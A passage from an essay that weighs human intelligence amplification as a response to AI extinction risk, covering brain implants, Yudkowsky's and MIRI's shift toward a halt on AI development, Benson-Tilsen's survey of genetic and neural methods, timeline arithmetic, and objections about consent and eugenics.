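Bostrom's argument is strong against Musk's plan to increase bandwidth, but weaker against an implant that changes how the brain works. In 2022, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who wrote the *HIA and X-risk* essays, proposed such an implant in *Prosthetic connectivity*. It would use electrodes and wires to connect distant parts of the same brain. More than half of the human cerebrum consists of long-range nerve fibres, which suggests to him that these connections are very valuable and that lack of space limited how many could evolve.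 Wires might take up less space, and could also create connections that never evolved. For example, signals from the areas used in abstract thought might go to the visual cortex, so that a person could look for patterns in their own thinking.

The neurons would learn to use the new connections themselves, so no computer would have to interpret the signals. Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal to link two people's brains relied on the same idea. But Benson-Tilsen calls his version pure speculation and lists reasons it might fail. The brain may already have all the connections it can use. Electrodes also damage the tissue around them, and he thinks a large effect would probably take more than a million electrodes, while Neuralink's first implant had 1,024.

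Ultrasound might eventually reach much more of the brain without surgery. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) states that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, and that the physics of ultrasound would allow a million separate points. In June the company published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. It hopes to infer thoughts from changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity by a second or more. That could reveal what someone is thinking about, but it would be a slow way to exchange ideas and would not improve them.

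### Yudkowsky's change of plan

In 2006 Yudkowsky refused to stop work on Friendly AI to wait for augmented humans, and thought that stopping a dangerous technology was usually impossible. By April 2022 he had written that humanity was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He suggested that year that much smarter people might solve alignment, which would allow a ban to end. *HIA and X-risk part 1* describes enhancement as his main proposed way out, provided that someone first delays AI. He later summarized his message to humanity as "back off and augment".

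MIRI, which Yudkowsky had helped to found in 2000 to speed up AI, made a similar change. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the organisation now considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time and would prioritise persuading governments to agree on a halt to AI development.

His view of enhancement had changed much less. He believed, as he had in 2006, that it could not match the pace of AI. But he had lost hope of a transparent, stable AI, because companies were building opaque neural networks instead. A worldwide ban was no easier to achieve than before, but he no longer saw a better option.

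Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book. *Why would making humans smarter help?* compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who were often sure they knew how to make gold and were always wrong. Most sciences can survive such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the first mistake with a superintelligence would kill everyone, so its builders must know beforehand whether their solution works. They point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and hope that people one or two steps beyond him or von Neumann would also notice when they were fooling themselves.

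This is a demanding standard. Suppose that 1 in 100 proposed solutions would work, and that a panel of experts approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. The chance that an approved solution works is then

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8 per cent.

To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the panel must approve only about one bad solution in a thousand. Its members would have to make a hundred times fewer errors of this kind.

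It is uncertain whether higher intelligence would bring such an improvement. Einstein submitted a paper in 1936 arguing that gravitational waves do not exist, and a referee found the mistake. Von Neumann published a proof in 1932 that quantum mechanics could not rest on hidden variables, but it depended on an unjustified assumption that most physicists overlooked for over thirty years. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people more intelligent than either man, so these examples don't refute them. But the examples suggest that the ability to find deep theories is partly separate from the ability to doubt one's own, and the genetic methods select for the first.

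Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the more popular plan of having AI solve alignment. They object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Some LessWrong readers thought Yudkowsky's own plan to enhance humans was no different, since it also hands the problem to a future intelligence. One argued that if people knew how to keep enhanced humans trustworthy, they could control AIs even more easily, because they could inspect and restrict a machine in ways that would be wrong with a person. Others replied that enhancement would add intelligence to people who already have ordinary human motives, while the AI plan requires giving those motives to a system that is already intelligent.

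That reply is convincing for small changes. It gets weaker as enhancement moves beyond the range in which anyone has seen how people behave.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the book's website, says that even a team that failed to solve alignment might help in other ways. Smarter people might design better treaties, and if they also made medicine advance quickly, there would be less reason to gamble on AI for new cures. The page invites scientists, investors and regulators to get in touch.

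### A survey of methods

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of ways to produce such people. Benson-Tilsen believes that nobody alive can work out how to build AI that leads to a good future, and that the necessary philosophy is probably beyond the current population in the few decades available. He therefore wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence. On a bell curve, about one person in 10¹² is that intelligent, so there has probably never been one. He aims no higher because every change to human development adds risk.

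| Method | What he expects or requires | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or editing an embryo's whole genome | 50 IQ points or more | Preparing the cell to develop normally |
| Editing genes in adult brains | At most 2 or 3 SD | Getting the editor into enough cells |
| Connecting distant areas of one brain | More than a million connections | Electrodes kill neurons |
| Linking two people's brains | Perhaps a hundredth as many connections | May not deepen thought |
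| Transplanting neurons | More than 100 million cells | Getting them to join existing circuits |
| Emulating a brain on a computer | No estimate | Could lead to dangerous AI |

He is confident only about the first method. Adult gene editing would have a smaller effect because many of the relevant genes act in childhood. Emulation worries him most, since an incomplete copy of a brain might have distorted values and could be expanded without limit. He dismisses nootropics and brain training as "weaksauce". He is less sure about magnetic brain stimulation, which he thinks might remove inhibitions but probably would not raise the limit of a person's insight.

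The genetic method resembles iterated embryo selection but is faster. Cells normally shuffle their chromosomes once per generation, when the body makes eggs and sperm. Benson-Tilsen calculates that if scientists could make cultured cells do this repeatedly and keep the best result each time, they could apply more than 10 SD of selection in a few months for about $100,000. But eggs and sperm also carry chemical marks that control which genes are active in the embryo, and nobody knows how to give a cultured cell the right ones. He considers this the main obstacle.

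His figure of 50 points comes from multiplying the selection by the accuracy of the polygenic score. The best score he cited explained about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, and he rounded this down to a ninth:

10 SD × √(1/9) ≈ 3.3 SD, or 50 IQ points.

That is less than half of what he needs. If the children varied around their new average as much as people do now, about one in 9,000 would reach +7 SD. A score that explained half of the variation would raise the average itself to 10 × √0.5, or about 7.1 SD. His claim that scientists already know enough about which genomes would produce geniuses is therefore true of ordinary geniuses, but not of the people he wants. Both calculations assume that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the observed range.

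In March 2026 he asked the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, to fund the field. *New cause area* (2026), which he posted under the name TsviBT, argues that donors neglect it. In April he announced in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026) that the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2–4 million that year to projects for human enhancement and empowerment. Merge Labs had started with at least sixty times as much money. He would advise on the grants, and besides genetic research he wanted tests that could detect a real rise in intelligence and studies of whether brain implants could produce one.

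### Twenty years to grow up

Riccardo Zucco, a reader of Benson-Tilsen's proposal, objected that an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years, and that AI may reach the human level long before then. Benson-Tilsen thought 15 to 20 years might be enough, because von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at about twenty. But the method does not exist yet. If scientists perfected it in 2036, the first children would start work in the 2050s, and they would still have to solve the problem.

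AI is advancing on a much shorter timescale. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Twenty years is about 170 times as long as a six-week delay and at least 2,400 times as long as its estimated effect.

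Benson-Tilsen replies that it is unreasonable to put the chance of AI arriving within 15 years above 80 per cent. He estimates that if funding brought enhanced people in 40 years instead of 50, the risk of extinction would fall by roughly a percentage point.

To see what that estimate depends on, suppose that AI has the same chance of arriving each year, and that the enhanced people would prevent a disaster one time in five if they were ready first. Having them ready in year 40 instead of year 50 helps only if AI arrives between those years.

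| Even chance of AI by | Chance it arrives in years 40–50 | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.3% | 0.06 points |
| Year 15 | 5.8% | 1.2 points |
| Year 30 | 8.2% | 1.6 points |

His figure is reasonable for someone who thinks there is an even chance that AI will take 15 years or more. For someone who expects it in about five years, the benefit is twenty times smaller. The events of 2026 favour the shorter estimate. Even so, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.06 percentage points could be worth a few million dollars.

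Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept the timeline objection. They write in their supplement that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They want a large number of enhanced researchers to have years or decades for the task, so AI companies must shut down first. This makes their plan consistent, but dependent on a long halt. If the method takes ten years to develop, the children take twenty to grow up and the research takes ten or more, the halt would have to last at least forty years.

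Enhanced people might make such a long halt harder to maintain. *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in huge data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and may need only an ordinary computer. Inspectors can find a data centre by its use of power and chips, but they cannot easily find a few people thinking about algorithms. Blue research also depends more on exceptional talent, so enhancement would speed up the work that a ban is least able to stop.

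Benson-Tilsen thinks a credible programme could help before any of the children had grown up, because people who saw a safer route to new cures and discoveries might feel less need to risk everything on AI. But it would have to be credible to people who expect AI to deliver the same things within a few years.

### Aims, missions and eugenics

Zucco also feared "unaligned" superhuman people, because they would keep human emotions and tribal loyalties. He suggested that a charity offering free cognitive enhancement might require recipients to accept a moral improvement too, though he admitted that someone would have to define what counted as one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They would only have to become clever enough to design a superintelligence, whereas the uploaded people in den Otter's 1999 plan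 would have had to stay sane while turning into one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power, and recommend starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution.

These precautions suit adults, whose conduct others have had years to observe, but not the method that Benson-Tilsen thinks will work, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. He also assumes the technology would be open to all parents, since he considers restricting it both impractical and morally fraught. The next generation would then include more geniuses, with all kinds of character, and a project could recruit from them as any other employer could.

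Open access solves part of the problem of consent, because a child born to ordinary parents who wanted a healthy, clever baby has no special duty to anyone. A child created for a mission would grow up with the heavy burden of knowing that its makers expected it to save the world, even if nobody ever forced it to do anything. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off major choices before a child can make them. Benson-Tilsen rejects coercion and accepts that a supergenius might prefer to do something else, so he proposes having many of them.

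If a project needs 100 researchers and one suitable person in 50 chooses to join, it needs a pool of 5,000 suitable people. With the polygenic scores of 2024, producing that many at +7 SD would take about 45 million selected children, or a third of all the babies born in the world each year. If +5 SD were enough, about 110,000 would do. With a score that explained half of the variation, 10,000 children would be enough even at +7 SD. Better prediction would therefore do more than larger budgets to make a voluntary programme possible.

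Other readers of the 2026 proposal objected to the whole subject as eugenics. A commenter called huw wrote that reopening the subject drove away people from groups that had suffered under eugenic policies, and damaged the movement's health work in poorer countries. Another, titotal, argued that inventors do not control how societies use a technology. If one nation embraced enhancement and its neighbour banned it, he expected the first to look down on the second, with the same consequences such contempt has usually had in the past. Benson-Tilsen answered that he opposes any state pressure on who has children, and that cheap, universal access would prevent a separate class from forming. He also expected enhanced children to vary so much that no clear line would divide them from others. His reply deals better with divisions within a country than between countries, because no inventor can make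 a foreign government offer the technology or keep it voluntary.

### Letting AI do the biology

Zucco suggested building a safe AI first and then letting it develop enhancement, which it could do far faster than people. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about uploading in 2002. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had spent about ten years on alignment, much of it at MIRI, and had concluded that the problem was nowhere near solved and that more money would hardly help. If he is right, Zucco's suggestion depends on a solution to alignment that enhanced humans were supposed to provide.

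AI short of superintelligence could still speed up the biological research needed to enhance humans. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AI built narrowly for biotechnology as a possible help, and a treaty could allow such systems while banning more general ones. They doubt that this would save people during an AI race, because the enhanced researchers would still need more time to solve alignment than their competitors would allow.

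AI would also speed up some methods more than others. If it made laboratory work ten times faster, a method that needed ten years of development and twenty for the children to grow up would take 21 years instead of 30. An adult method that needed ten years of development and two for the recipients to adapt would take three years instead of twelve. The more AI speeds up biology, the stronger the case for adult gene editing and brain implants, despite their lower expected ceilings. Even a gain of 2 or 3 SD, Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit, could matter if the recipients were already among the most able researchers alive and the gains did not shrink too much at that level. Adult recipients could also consent for themselves, and they would already have chosen the work.
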